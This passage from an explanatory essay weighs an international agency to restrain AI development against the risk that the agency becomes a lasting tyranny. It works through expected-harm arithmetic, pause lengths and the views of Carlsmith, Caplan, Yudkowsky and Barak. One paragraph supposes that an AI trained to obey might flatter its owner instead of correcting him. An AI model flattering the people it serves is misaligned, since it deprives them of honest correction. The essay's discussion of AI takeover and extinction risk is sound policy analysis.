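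With these numbers, lowering the risk from 50% to 10% prevents 40 units of harm. If *t* is 5% and *c* is 1, an agency that achieved this would do more harm than good only if lasting tyranny were more than 7.8 times as bad as extinction. If tyranny were exactly as bad as extinction, the agency would have to add a 39% chance of it for the harm to equal the benefit.

Carlsmith does not conclude that the world should have such an agency. His "most salient concern" about restraint is that it might concentrate power, especially if countries merged their AI work into one project or let one country enforce the rules with overwhelming force. He distinguishes both from ordinary regulation within a country, such as aircraft approval, where the regulator doesn't build aircraft itself. He is also sceptical of people in AI safety who treat permanent authoritarianism as too unlikely or too mild to matter.

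He thinks the length of a pause makes a large difference. On one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months. If the leader stopped and a secret project with a tenth of its computing power kept improving its methods at that rate, the project would catch up in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years.

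A pause of a few years might therefore need only controls on chips. A pause of decades would mean watching research everywhere, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to do that with confidence "extremely scary". In the formula, *t* and *c* both rise the longer the agency has to last. Carlsmith also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

Some people who fear unsafe AI have defended a stranger view, that an AI obeying one person or a small group might be less dangerous than powerful AI in everybody's hands. If many people had an AI capable of taking over the world, it would take only one vicious owner to try. They argue that past dictators were often cruel because they were afraid, whereas a single ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear. They add that most people wish others more good than harm, and that a secure ruler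 could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

But rulers have also been cruel to people who posed no threat to them. King Leopold II of Belgium governed the Belgians under a constitution, while his private regime in the Congo subjected people to mass killing, mutilation and forced labour. He treated people very differently depending on whether they could restrain him. A ruler served by machines would not even need other people's labour. And an AI trained to obey might flatter its owner instead of correcting him, as courtiers often have. Most defenders of this view would prefer that nobody build such an AI, and regard a single ruler only as the lesser evil.

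Changing one number at a time shows what these people actually disagree about. Caplan's fear of world government is among the strongest, but an interviewer for 80,000 Hours described him as sceptical that AI has a meaningful chance of going terribly wrong. If he thinks that chance is below 1%, he should reject the agency in the worked examples even if it could never become a tyranny.

Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, might accept Caplan's highest figure for tyranny, 25%, but believe the agency would cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 40%. The two sides balance at *T* = 196, so this person should accept the agency unless lasting tyranny is nearly twice as bad as extinction. Caplan and Yudkowsky could agree about how dangerous governments are and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree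 about *a*.

Barak and Carlsmith both work on AI safety and take the danger seriously, so they disagree less about *a* than about whether people can concentrate power for a while and then take it back. Someone who expects an agency to close on schedule, or voters to close it, can expect later generations to repair the damage from its abuses. But someone who thinks no one would ever give up such power has to count every later generation among its victims, and should accept the agency only if the danger from AI is very high.
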